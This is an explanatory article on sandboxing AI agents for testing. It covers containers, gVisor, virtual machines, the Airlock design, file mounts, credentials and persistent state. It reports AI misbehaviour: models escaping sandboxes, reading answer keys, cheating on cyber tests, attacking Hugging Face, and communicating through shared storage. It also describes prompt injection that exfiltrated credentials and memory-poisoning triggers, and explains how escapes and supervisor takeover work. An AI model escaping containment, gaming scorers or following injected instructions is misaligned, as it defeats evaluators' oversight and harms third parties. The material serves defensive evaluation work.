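# Sandboxing AI systems during development and testing

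## What a test sandbox is and what it has to contain

A sandbox is an environment that limits what the code running in it can read, write, use and contact. Programmers use sandboxes to run software they have no reason to trust. AI developers and outside evaluators use them to test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Such a test only works if the model can actually attempt the task, so the evaluator has to let it try without letting it reach anything important. The sandbox therefore contains a practice target and some tools, and it limits memory, storage and network access.

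The need became pressing when models began to act as well as answer. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, contrast passive models, which respond to a prompt with text and stop there, with systems that plan, keep a memory and work through tools. An agent, in this sense, is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that acts over many steps. The harness is the software that passes the model's requests to its tools and returns the results. (Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, use "harness" more widely, for the whole working environment around a model.)

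The host is the machine and operating system that a sandbox runs on. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files and devices. Two common forms of sandbox are containers and virtual machines. A container is an isolated group of processes that shares the host's kernel, while a virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A credential is a password, key or token that grants access to a system. Egress is network traffic that leaves the sandbox.

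The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI*, a guide to sandboxes for coding agents, describes a sandbox that contains the project the agent is working on, a network connection restricted by a policy, and anything the user chooses to bring in. The agent cannot reach the host's other files, running programs or stored credentials.

### The path of a tool call

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released an open-source toolkit called Inspect in May 2024. According to AISI, its users include the evaluation organisations METR and Apollo Research. The toolkit's documentation, AISI's *Sandboxing*, includes a test small enough to follow step by step. The model has to say whether the current directory contains a file named "bar.txt". Inspect creates a container, copies a file with that name into it, and starts the test.

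1. Inspect sends the question to the model, along with descriptions of the tools on offer. The model runs on inference servers, the machines that hold it and compute its output. These belong to a company that sells access or, as AISI also allows for, to the evaluator.
2. The model generates a structured request that names a tool, here one for listing files, and a directory. It can do no more than this. AISI's *Custom Tools* is explicit that models "do not call the Python function directly".
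3. Inspect, which is the harness here, reads the request and calls the matching function. That function runs in Inspect's own process, outside the sandbox.
4. The function sends a single command, the standard one for listing a directory, into the container. The container runs it.
5. The listing comes back to the function, Inspect adds it to the conversation, and the model generates its next message, which should be "Yes".

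Real tests repeat this loop many times. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes the loop in capture-the-flag exercises, where the agent searches a practice system for a hidden string. Every tool output leads to a new message from the model until the attempt ends, and if the model writes a message without a tool call, the harness inserts a line telling it to continue. When a command runs too long or lacks permission, Inspect reports the error to the model, which can then try another approach.

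Only step 4 happens inside the sandbox. The container holds a file and a few programs, but not the model or its weights, the numbers learned in training that define the model. A typical test sandbox therefore confines the model's actions, while the model itself runs on inference servers that need their own protection. In an escape, a command or a program it started crosses the sandbox boundary, and the model keeps running in the same data centre. The popular image of a model "breaking out" is therefore misleading. For the weights to move, someone or something would also have to get into the inference servers.

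The harness is outside too, which is easier to overlook. AISI warns that cutting off a container's network does not restrict the evaluation process or the model provider, so a custom tool can still go online from outside the container, and Inspect's web search tool bypasses the container. AISI's *Standard Tools* describes another tool that executes the model's code on the provider's infrastructure instead of in an Inspect sandbox. Readers therefore learn little from being told that a test "ran in a sandbox" unless they also know which of the agent's tools send their work there.

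METR's own test platform, Hawk, separates the process that runs the evaluation from the sandbox. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* treats that process as trusted and the sandbox as untrusted. The trusted process makes every call to the model and has open egress, because it needs to reach the model and install software. The sandbox's egress is closed unless someone opens it. The sandbox has neither a credential for the model nor the model's address, so code that the agent runs there has no credential to steal.

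Sandbox layouts vary, though all of those described here keep the model's weights outside. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first built its desktop agent Claude Cowork with the whole agent loop inside a virtual machine. According to the company's *How we contain Claude across products*, any failure while the virtual machine was starting made the product unusable, so its engineers moved the loop out and left only code execution inside. They considered the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still enforces the file and network limits on any code the agent runs. One advantage of the earlier layout was that no process outside the virtual machine could grant the agent an exception. In a variant at AISI, the agent runs inside the sandbox but sees only dummy keys and model addresses, and an intermediary server sits between it and the real ones.

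These sandboxes are all vulnerable because something outside them has to read their output. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, an August 2025 post, raises the possibility that sandboxed agents will one day use injection attacks (input that a program mistakes for instructions) against Inspect's own code. AISI was still working on mitigations at the time.

### Why a test needs containment

Developers train the models they release to refuse dangerous requests, and they add classifiers, smaller programs that detect and block such requests or the answers to them. Both interfere with capability tests. If a model refuses to attack the practice network, the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could, and an outsider who later gets around the refusals will be able to use whatever ability it has. So evaluators who want to know the most a model can do switch these safeguards off. Paubox's *AI Safety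 Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026) reports AISI's statement that in one set of tests it had deliberately disabled the providers' cyber classifiers and permitted internet access.

The version of a model being tested can be more dangerous than the one released to the public, because it is less restrained and testers may instruct it to attack something. The sandbox therefore has to replace much of the protection that a released product gets from the model's own restraint.

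Evaluators also cannot simply lock everything down. AISI points out that they can hardly predict which tools a model will need in a long task, how good it will be with them, or whether it will pursue goals of its own. The institute found that existing sandboxes might run Python code safely but block the files or the internet access that a realistic task requires. Its answer is to treat isolation as three separate settings:

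- Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model has, and whether it can execute code at all.
- Host isolation keeps the model's code from escaping to, or damaging, the machine underneath.
- Network isolation controls contact with other systems, the internet included.

A chemistry quiz may need no tools, in which case host and network isolation hardly matter. A hacking exercise needs code execution and some network access, so containment depends mainly on isolating the host. At AISI, the technical leads and the senior people responsible for the evaluation decide case by case how to isolate it, with virtual machines as the option for high-risk work.

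In that 2025 post, AISI said its main concern at the time was accidental damage to infrastructure, though it was increasingly running tests that told models to escape the sandbox. The concern was less hypothetical a year later, when Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

Software flaws make the boundary between a sandbox and its host especially hard to trust in cyber evaluations, because finding unknown flaws is one of the skills these evaluations are meant to measure. AISI tells users of Inspect that they must install security updates for the container software and the host themselves, because the toolkit does not check for them. But updates repair only known flaws, so they don't protect against a zero-day, which is a flaw that someone exploits before those who could fix it know about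 it.

### Harmful outputs and their causes

A test can cause four kinds of harm, and tracing a tool call's path shows how much a sandbox affects each.

Sandboxes are mainly for containing actions that affect other systems. Lecture slides on operating-system isolation from UT Austin give the example of a student's homework that an automatic grader has to run. The homework could steal the grader's keys, rewrite the tests so that it passes, use so much computing power that every other job has too little, or leave behind a program that keeps running after the grading ends. The slides apply the same list to an agent that runs code from an unfamiliar source. An agent with network access could also affect every machine it can contact.

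Harmful files and code can do nothing until someone runs them. An agent that writes working malware inside a sealed container has hurt nobody, but evaluators usually want to examine what the agent made, and they lose the container's protection when they copy the file out.

Dangerous information in text largely bypasses the sandbox. If a model explains how to make a weapon, the explanation goes from the inference servers to the harness and into the log without passing through a container. The log is then hazardous, however strict the container's settings are.

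The last kind is a change to the model through training. Developers often use reinforcement learning, which means running a model on tasks and then adjusting its weights towards whatever behaviour scored well. These runs take place in sandboxes much like those for testing. If an agent earned its score by breaking a rule, the adjustment makes rule-breaking more likely next time, and the new weights carry that tendency out of the sandbox even if the developers delete every file inside it.

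Anthropic sorts the risks from agents by cause into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. The company drew up this list for its products. In a test, the user is an evaluator who asks for harmful behaviour on purpose, so misuse there means a staff member pointing the agent at the wrong target or using a model that lacks safeguards for personal purposes.

Misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task, look through a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognise a benchmark and decrypt its answer key. Axios reports that AISI found every model it tested tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations at least some of the time, where cheating means taking an action that is out of scope or expressly forbidden. In Anthropic's experience, more capable models make fewer blunders but are also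 better at finding routes to a goal that no one thought to prohibit.

Outside attacks include ordinary hacking of the systems that run the test and prompt injection, in which malicious instructions in a model's input override what it was supposed to do. Chhabra and colleagues distinguish direct injection, where the attacker writes the prompt, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants the instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. A test agent with internet access is exposed to indirect injection.

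The three causes can be hard to tell apart. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send out the colleague's credentials. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. The attacker was outside the session, the user was innocent, and the model followed its instructions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have worked, namely blocking outbound network traffic and keeping the credentials out of reach. Those limits work whoever is at fault, which is a good reason to build them first. They still have to be stronger to contain a capable agent with orders to escape than to stop a careless command, because the agent will keep looking for a gap after its first attempt fails.

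### Sandboxes and their neighbours

A regulatory sandbox is a legal scheme in which a regulator lets firms try out products under supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. The European Union's AI Act provides for such schemes. They are different from test sandboxes and need not involve any technical isolation.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside. A container with its network switched off is not air-gapped if the harness can still access it. METR notes that its trusted process, which is itself online, can run commands and move files in every container through the software that manages them, whatever the network rules. A test behind an air gap needs an on-site copy of the model and all the test's software in advance. AISI gives instructions for downloading Inspect's components beforehand for such machines.

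A sandbox limits what an agent can do, while monitoring tracks what it does. Evaluators generally want both, but the two fail differently. A monitor can miss a bad action among the good ones, whereas a closed network connection blocks all traffic, so nobody has to identify the bad actions. When Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked users to approve each action, they approved about 93% of requests, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention the more requests they saw. An automated replacement catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they happen.

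Model-level safeguards are the refusals, classifiers and training that make a model unlikely to do harm. They can be very good. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark of prompt injection, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, rising to 5 to 6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. An agent in a long test also gets many attempts at whatever it is trying to do. In a test of maximum capability, the evaluators have turned some of these safeguards off.

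## Separating a model's code and working memory from the host

When evaluators have switched off a model's refusals and classifiers, the sandbox alone has to isolate the agent's code from the host. The common boundaries are containers, user-space kernels, virtual machines and confidential virtual machines. They differ mainly in how much host software the agent's code can interact with, and all depend on page tables.

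### Page tables and memory limits

A process is a running program together with the memory it uses. Each time the program reads or writes, the processor looks up the address in a page table to find the real location in the machine's memory. The table maps memory in blocks (pages, commonly 4 kilobytes each) and records whether the program may read, change or execute what is in each one. The kernel keeps a table for each process and switches tables whenever it switches processes. So two programs can both store something at address 5,000, and their data will be in different parts of the memory chips. Neither can read the other's data, because none of its addresses lead there. If programs need to exchange data, the kernel can put the same page in both tables.

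Only the kernel can edit these page tables, so the separation depends on the kernel being secure. Code that takes over the kernel can add any page of the machine's memory to its own table.

A memory limit restricts how much memory a container can use, not which memory it can read. If a test's configuration gives a container 2 gigabytes, the kernel counts the pages the container uses and refuses more once it reaches the cap. This stops a runaway program from taking memory that other programs need. Whatever its limit, a process can read only the pages in its page table, and it could read a credential if the wrong page were there. gVisor's *Security Model*, the documentation of a sandbox discussed below, accordingly treats control groups, the Linux feature that enforces such limits, as a defence against resource exhaustion and denial of service.

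### Containers

A Linux container combines several separate features of the operating system. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) lists these features and explains why Amazon Web Services (AWS) wanted something stronger than containers for running its customers' code. Namespaces give the container its own list of processes, users and network interfaces. Control groups cap its processor time and memory. The container also gets its own file tree, and a filter limits its system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, for instance to open a file. Agache and colleagues consider the filter the most important of these features for security.

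The filter can't be very strict, because every blocked call risks breaking some program. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu Linux needed 224, plus 52 variants of a catch-all call for controlling devices. An agent in a realistic hacking test installs and runs tools that nobody listed in advance, so its filter will probably have to allow a number of calls closer to Ubuntu's than to the trivial program's.

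The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. For a container, it includes the whole host kernel, which the agent's code calls directly. A single exploitable flaw in any part of the kernel that the filter leaves reachable lets that code escape its container and access neighbouring ones, because the same kernel holds all their page tables. Even without such a flaw, information can leak between containers. This has happened through the kernel's status files, which programs read to learn about the system.

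### User-space kernels

gVisor, a sandbox that originated at Google, puts a substitute kernel between the program and the real one. The substitute is called the Sentry, and it runs as an ordinary process. When a program in the sandbox makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and the Sentry carries it out with its own code. If the Sentry needs something from the host, it makes a call of its own from a short list. It never passes the program's call through. The Sentry cannot create network connections on the host unless the operator turns on host networking. A separate helper process manages the container's files and can open them on the Sentry's behalf, though in a mode called directfs the Sentry opens them itself.

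The host kernel remains in the trusted computing base, but the agent's code can no longer choose the arguments of the calls that reach it. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* describes a two-layer sandbox, with Linux's own restrictions wrapped around the Sentry. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the Sentry gains control of a process that can do very little on the host, and would normally need another flaw to escape. A single flaw in the host kernel is still enough if the attacker can trigger it indirectly, through the few calls that the Sentry makes on a program's behalf. The Sentry's developers write it in Go, which prevents many common memory errors, and test it continuously with malformed inputs. But it is a large amount of new code, and researchers have found weaknesses in its network component.

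Anthropic runs the code that Claude writes in its chat product inside gVisor, with a file system that lasts for one session. Google Cloud's GKE Sandbox uses gVisor and small virtual machines to keep untrusted code away from its servers' kernels. gVisor's developers reject the idea that it ranks neatly between containers and virtual machines. They point out that the software supporting a virtual machine can be more complex than a simple system call and often runs on the host with no sandbox of its own.

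### Virtual machines

The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, treats the kernel inside each virtual machine (the guest kernel) as untrusted. The guest kernel manages page tables for its own processes. The processor translates the addresses in those tables into real memory locations through a second set of page tables, which the host controls. An agent that takes over the guest kernel can rewrite the first set but still has no address that leads to the host's memory.

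The hypervisor is most of what the host and guest share. On Linux it usually consists of KVM, which is part of the host kernel, and an ordinary program that emulates disks, network cards and other devices. That program is traditionally QEMU, which adds over 1.4 million lines of code to KVM's 120,000. The emulated devices are the main concern because the guest constantly sends them data, and one exploitable flaw in how the host handles that data lets the guest escape.

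AWS's Firecracker runs microVMs, which are virtual machines with only a few devices, and has about 50,000 lines of code. It uses less than 5 megabytes of memory per microVM beyond what the guest needs and starts the guest's software in under 125 milliseconds, so it is practical to create a fresh virtual machine for every test run. Several services that run agents' code use Firecracker or gVisor. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) names E2B as a user of Firecracker and Modal as a user of gVisor.

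Firecracker's trusted computing base includes host kernel code as well as its own 50,000 lines, because its developers left scheduling, memory management and disk access to the host's Linux kernel. They acknowledge that this makes the base larger, but argue that the hypervisor relies on heavily used parts of the kernel, and that in one study only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used code.

How well a virtual machine contains a capable agent is now in dispute. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) reports a tester's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much attack surface, and that even a display adds some. This is a stronger argument for removing virtual devices, as Firecracker's developers did, than for abandoning virtual machines.

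The location of the other restrictions also matters. The virtual machine in Anthropic's Cowork has six main isolation mechanisms. The guest kernel enforces four of them, so an agent with full control of the guest could switch those off, leaving only the two outside the guest.

### Shared processors and leftover memory

None of these boundaries separates programs inside a processor core. To save time, a core predicts which instructions and data it will need next and starts processing them early. It discards the results of wrong predictions, but traces remain in its caches and small internal buffers, and a program that later runs on the same core can sometimes infer another program's data from them. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Meltdown to show that a process could read kernel memory this way. Every process's page table listed the kernel's pages and marked them as off limits,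 but processors used the data before they had finished checking the mark. Page-table isolation fixed this by removing nearly all kernel pages from the tables that ordinary processes use.

In *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*, Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023) tested known microarchitectural attacks against Firecracker. They found that the microVM itself added almost no protection, and that the host and guest kernels and processor microcode updates provided most of it. One attack worked between microVMs but not between ordinary processes on the same host, and AWS's setup advice omitted the kernel setting that stops it. Another leaked data despite all the recommended countermeasures, even when the microVMs took turns on a core instead of running on it simultaneously. AWS replied that additional measures protected its own services. It agreed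 that Firecracker alone does not protect against such attacks and planned to update its advice.

The remedies are to clear a core's internal buffers when it switches from one user to another, or to avoid sharing cores. Many cores run two programs at once, and switching that feature off can reduce a processor's computing power by up to 30%. For a cloud company, this means fewer customers per machine. A developer testing a dangerous model can take the easier option of running the test on machines that do no other work and hold no valuable credentials.

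Memory left over from an earlier run is a more ordinary problem. Linux clears a page before giving it to another process, but it doesn't clear the memory of a process that keeps running. If a harness reuses the same Python session for two tests, the second can find the first one's variables, perhaps including the answers. The operator should end every process between runs or, better, destroy the virtual machine and start a new one from an image made before any test began. An image that includes saved memory can bring old data back. Some hosts also save space by keeping a single copy of identical pages from different virtual machines. Operators should turn this off for untrusted code, because timing differences can reveal whether another virtual machine holds the same page.

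Graphics processors (GPUs) have their own memory, which has to be cleared separately. Most test sandboxes have no GPU because the model runs elsewhere, and Firecracker's developers deleted the GPU driver from the code they started with. If a task needs a GPU, a container uses the host's GPU driver, which becomes part of the trusted computing base. A virtual machine can instead take over a whole GPU, and the operator has to clear that GPU's memory before the next run. On the inference servers, GPU memory holds the model's weights and each conversation's saved intermediate results. The sandbox can't keep those results separate between runs, so the server software has to do it.

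### Keeping the supervisor out of reach

The text that an agent's model receives at each step is also a kind of working memory, but page tables can't divide it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares this text to a process's memory. The paper reports that all four open-source agent runtimes it studied put trusted instructions and untrusted data into the same text, and checked file access at the same privilege level as they processed input. This is like letting a program overwrite the code that checks its permissions, which an operating system does not allow.

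A capable agent would gain the most from controlling the code that checks its actions. In many setups, a supervisor program, which may be part of the harness, decides which files and network destinations the agent can use, holds the credentials and writes the log. If the agent takes over the supervisor, it can bypass the rules, and the log is no longer reliable. After its models attacked Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI began to require stronger isolation for the code its models write. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the requirement also covers software that an attacker could compromise while it processes a model's outputs.

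Confidential virtual machines can isolate the supervisor. In an ordinary virtual machine, the host controls the second set of page tables and can read everything in the guest. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture gives control of those tables to a small piece of trusted firmware instead. The host still provides the memory and decides when the guest runs, but it can't read or change the guest's private memory. Intel and AMD have their own versions.

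This protection seems poorly suited to a test sandbox because it defends the guest against the host, and an evaluator mostly wants the reverse. If the agent and its supervisor both ran inside one confidential virtual machine, the supervisor would be as exposed to the agent as it was without the protection.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), from Imperial College London and Microsoft, uses two confidential virtual machines. The agent and its tools run in one, and the supervisor runs in the other, called the Airlock machine. The firmware gives the two machines a region of shared memory that the host cannot read, and prevents the agent's machine from sharing memory with anything else. The agent has no disk or network card that it can use independently. When its code tries to open a file or a connection, the request goes through the shared memory to the Airlock machine, which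 checks it against the user's policy, carries it out or refuses it, and logs it. The agent holds fake credentials, which the supervisor replaces with real ones for approved requests.

The threat model is severe. The attacker may control the agent from the start and may have taken over the kernel of the agent's machine. The host's operating system and hypervisor may be malicious too, and may be helping the agent. Provided that the hardware, the firmware and the Airlock machine work correctly, Abdollahi and colleagues claim four guarantees:

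- File and network requests through the shared channel remain subject to the policy.
- The agent cannot directly read the credentials kept in the Airlock machine.
- The host cannot read or alter the traffic between the two machines, or impersonate either of them.
- The agent cannot suppress or change the audit log.

If an attacker compromises the Airlock machine itself, enforcement and credential protection fail. Log entries already copied to an external ledger survive, but the attacker may be able to erase records of the last few seconds of file accesses and of some network requests.

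The exclusions are physical attacks, hardware or firmware flaws, denial of service, wrong answers from the agent, and misuse of services that the policy allows. The design alone doesn't protect stored data. It also leaves some covert channels, paths that can carry information although nobody designed them for communication. For example, the agent's machine still has to contact the host to read certain device settings, and it could encode data in the values or timing of those accesses.

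Very little I/O now passes through the host, but the trusted computing base still includes a complete Linux kernel in the Airlock machine, the supervisor, and the programs that serve files and connections. The agent constantly sends requests to some of this code, and one exploitable flaw there would let the agent break through the boundary. Airlock's advantage is that the agent can attack this code only through a narrow interface.

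Airlock offers evaluators too little protection in one case, when the agent reaches the network without passing through the Airlock machine, for example by taking over the host. The only remaining guarantee is that the agent won't have the user's credentials. This would help someone whose agent books flights, but it does much less for a laboratory testing a hacking agent, which could attack a stranger's server without those credentials.

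### Airlock's measured costs

The prototype's best result is for signalling, in which one machine notifies the other that work is waiting in the shared memory. The median round trip took 9.9 microseconds when the firmware delivered the notices directly, compared with 38.5 microseconds when they went through the host.

The design is slower at moving large amounts of data. Compared with a connection between two processes in a single confidential virtual machine, Airlock's connection between the two machines was slightly faster for 64-byte messages, at 30.9 microseconds against 35.3. At 256 kilobytes it took more than twice as long, and throughput was 51 to 70% lower. Putting the two processes in separate containers added at most 13% overhead. File access had no more than 14% overhead, except when a program had to wait for every small write to be safely on disk before it continued, which reduced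 throughput by 35%.

An agent spends most of its time waiting for the model, so users would notice less of the slowdown than the throughput figures suggest. On 12 benchmark tasks, with six runs each, local work rose from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds per task (33%), while total time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds (7%). Turning on the external ledger raised total time to 95.0 seconds, because each new encrypted web connection must wait for the ledger to record it.

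These comparisons measure the overhead of splitting one confidential virtual machine into two. They exclude the overhead of confidential computing itself because the baseline was already a confidential virtual machine. The agent's machine had two virtual processors and the baseline had three, which may explain part of the slowdown.

No commercial processor with Arm's confidential computing features was available when the team built Airlock. They used a development board whose chip lacks the necessary hardware, including the checks that keep the host out of protected memory, and imitated the protected environment in software. The timings are therefore approximations. Abdollahi and colleagues expect real hardware to be faster, mainly because it should handle device interrupts with less involvement from the host.

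Tests on a board without the hardware checks can't show whether those checks would withstand an attack. A separate emulator confirmed that the software works as intended, but the case for Airlock's security rests on reasoning about its design. One part of that design needs a newer generation of interrupt controller than the board has. Until that controller is available, the host can observe some of the signals between the two machines.

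## Limiting what can be read, written and kept

Page tables and hypervisors keep an agent's code out of the host's memory. Files need separate limits because an agent has to read some, change others and save its results, and a file remains after the program that wrote it ends.

### Choosing which files exist

An operating system arranges files in a tree of folders, and a program finds a file by its path through the tree, such as /work/report.txt. A sandbox normally has its own tree, to which the evaluator attaches ("mounts") only the folders that the task needs. A program in the sandbox can't open the host's other files because no path in its tree leads to them. This is safer than listing forbidden folders, since the evaluator doesn't have to think of everything worth hiding.

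Some environments called sandboxes don't give the agent a separate file system. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxes*, Inspect's "local" type runs the agent's commands in the same file system as the evaluation. It is suitable only when the whole evaluation is already running inside another sandbox.

Each mount has a permission, and any attempt to change a file on a read-only mount fails. Many programs stop working if they can't write anything, so sandboxes often combine read-only files with some writable scratch space. Poolside, which makes coding agents, lets users choose between read-write access, where the agent's changes appear directly in the user's files, and read-only access, where the changes go to scratch space and the originals stay unchanged.

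In Anthropic's Cowork, the user selects a workspace folder, and the virtual machine mounts that folder and one called .claude, which holds settings. Nothing else on the host is visible inside the virtual machine. A mount can be read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The last mode would suit an agent that tidies someone's documents, because the agent could add and edit files but not delete them. The user would still need a backup, since a program that can edit a file can usually overwrite everything in it. In companies, administrators can restrict which folders employees may mount. Anthropic accepts the risk that a misbehaving Claude could damage the workspace, and designed the mounts to limit damage to anything else.

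### Resolving a path before checking it

A symbolic link is a small file that contains the path of another file. When a program opens the link, the operating system opens the other file instead. A program can use a link to get around a poorly written permission check.

Suppose an agent may read only what is in /work, and software on the host fetches files for it. The agent requests /work/summary, which is a link to a file of passwords elsewhere on the host. If the software checks only the text of the path, it approves the request because the path begins with /work. The operating system then follows the link and opens the passwords. To prevent this, the software has to follow every link to find the file's real location, then check that this location is in an allowed folder. It should also confirm that the file it opens is the one it checked, in case a link changes in between. Anthropic warns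 other developers to follow links before checking the path, and Docker's agent sandboxes ignore links that point outside the workspace.

A private tree removes much of this danger. When a program inside the sandbox follows the link, the system looks for the target in the sandbox's own tree and finds nothing. The remaining danger comes from programs outside the sandbox that open files on the agent's behalf, such as the harness or a script that collects results, because they can often read much more of the host.

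### Temporary disks, snapshots and quotas

A temporary disk is one that the operator destroys after a single run. Operators should check which action destroys it. In Docker's agent sandboxes, files survive a restart and disappear only when the user deletes the sandbox, so a second test after a restart would start with files from the first. Some agents also have a store of skills (reusable instructions and scripts) that the sandbox shares with the host.

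A snapshot records the contents of a disk or a program's saved data at one moment, so that an operator can restore them later. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents' saved memories, uses such a saved state. In its first stage, malicious text enters the agent's memory, and the researchers verify that it is there. They then start two further stages separately from that state, so that neither can influence the other. One tests whether the agent acts on the text, and the other tests whether the agent can forget it. A disk snapshot also keeps any password stored on the disk, so the password will be present in every run that starts from that snapshot.

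A storage quota caps how much an agent can write but, like a memory limit, doesn't protect secrets. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing the security of agents, includes filling up the disk during an ordinary task among the harms it tests for. If the harness writes its log to the same disk, a full disk may also leave the evaluator without a record of what happened.

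### Credentials and answer keys

A read-only mount can't protect secrets such as credentials and answer keys, because the AI system can still read them. Such secrets should therefore stay out of the sandbox.

In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords. The virtual machine receives a token with reduced permissions for one session, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's credentials. An agent could still leak the token, but the loss would be limited to what the token allows while it remains valid.

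Some files give access the way credentials do, even though they don't look like credentials. One example is the Docker socket, a special file that programs on a host use to send commands to the container software. An agent that can use this file can control the host's containers. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a checklist with a rule never to mount the socket in the agent's environment.

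Wang and colleagues, whose main subject is test validity, built BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to look for ways to score highly on a benchmark without doing the tasks. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. These results show what an agent could do and don't measure how often models do it, but some models have taken such shortcuts. Wang and colleagues recount that IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, got about a quarter of its correct answers on the SWE-bench programming test by copying the official fixes from the projects' version histories. Hiding the answer file therefore isn't enough if the agent can still read the fixes in the version history.

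Agents can also interfere with the scoring. In SWE-bench, the scoring software restored the known test files before running them but left any new files the agent had added. The test software loaded some files automatically, so a submission could alter its own results. AISI's Inspect requires similar care because its scorers can run commands in the same containers as the agent's tools.

The checklist has 30 items. Its six rules on isolation mostly concern storage:

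- Run the scoring code outside the agent's container or virtual machine.
- Keep reference answers and scoring criteria out of the agent's file system.
- Mount test files and scoring programs read-only.
- Copy the agent's work out of its environment before inspecting it.
- Check that nobody has altered the scoring scripts before they run.
- If the agent and the scorer have to share an environment, use the operating system's permissions to separate their files.

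This separation is hard to add later. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair the benchmarks, and nearly all the original exploits stopped working. When they ran BenchJack again, it found new ones, and only four benchmarks had less than half their previous share of exploitable tasks. Those that held up already had strong isolation, predictable scoring and strict rules for reading the agent's output. Within three rounds of repairs, BenchJack could no longer find any exploitable tasks in two of them. A different attacker might still find some, because Claude Code did both the attacking and the repairing.

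### Dated files in FutureSim

When an agent is tested on forecasting past events, a single article published after the simulated date could give away an answer. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents forecast world events by replaying the news from January to March 2026. The agent answers 330 questions and can revise its forecasts as each simulated day brings new articles.

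The agent's private directory tree contains one folder of articles for each day up to the simulated date. About 7.12 million articles are available at the start, and another 244,000 arrive over 88 days. The search tool applies the same cutoff, so the agent can't use it to find later articles. The questions and the agent's current forecasts are in a read-only file. The agent can change a forecast only by calling a tool, and the environment then updates the file. The agent can't see the benchmark's code, the full dataset or the files of other runs, and it can write only in its own workspace.

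Goel and colleagues chose stored articles after a live search service leaked an answer. On the simulated date of 30 January, an agent asked about the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics and restricted its search to January. The service returned a page dated 9 January that named all three medallists, although the race took place in February. The filter failed because the page had newer text under an old date. A stored copy avoids this problem because it doesn't change after it is saved. A model could still know the outcome from its training data, so the questions concern events after that data ended.

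### State that outlives a run

Persistent state means files, caches, notes or settings that survive the end of a test run. Mount permissions don't stop this state from carrying information between runs, because one run may have permission to write it and a later run may have permission to read it.

A May 2026 software attack, unrelated to AI testing, shows how harm can spread through shared storage. Attackers compromised 84 releases of packages from TanStack, a software project. According to SLSA (2026), which publishes a standard for secure software builds, an automated job ran code from an outside contributor, and that code contaminated a shared package store. The job that publishes official releases later loaded packages from the same store, and the attackers' code used that job's permission to publish.

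Level 3 of the SLSA standard forbids a build from inserting false entries into another build's cache, obtaining the platform's secrets, or influencing the environment of a later build. SLSA argues that a platform meeting these rules would have stopped the contamination. The rules apply equally well to test runs, where a developer can have a trusted job fill the package store and give agents read-only access. If agents can write to the store, they may also be able to use it to communicate, as OpenAI discovered in May 2026.

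Settings files persist between sessions and can cause code to run. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a project folder contained a settings file with a command to run at startup, and Claude Code read the file before asking whether the user trusted the folder. It now waits for the user's answer before reading the file. An evaluator who opens an agent's workspace with ordinary programming tools takes a similar risk, because the agent may have written a file that those tools load automatically.

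Agents also save notes for themselves, and a harness may load these at the start of every session. In each of 104 tasks, Li and colleagues planted a rule in the agent's memory that linked a harmful action to an innocent phrase, such as a mention of the user's standard testing procedure. The user's request then included that phrase. Across twelve models, the share of these tasks that ended in an unsafe outcome ranged from 3.8% to 67.3%, and it exceeded 35% for ten models. The average was 42%, compared with 9% when the harmful instructions were in outside material such as web pages and emails. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differed in other ways, but it fits the researchers' view that agents trust their own memory too readily. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate, but it also judged every result, which is a reason to be cautious about its lead.

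*MemSecBench* found that every combination of harness and model it tested was susceptible to attacks on memory. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), another benchmark, success rates varied substantially with the design of the memory system. Evaluators therefore need to test the memory system that the finished product will use.

An agent's own notes can mislead it even when no attacker has tampered with them. Goel and colleagues saw models treat reasons and lessons they had written down earlier as established facts and then make overconfident mistakes.

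The simplest protection is a fresh environment for every run, with no notes and no writable cache. This suits a test that takes one session, but it would ruin a test of delayed harm, because the operator would delete the planted rule before the agent could act on it. It could also understate what an agent can do. In FutureSim, two of the models improved over the simulated period only with a harness that added structured notes and other aids, though the other aids may explain some of the improvement.

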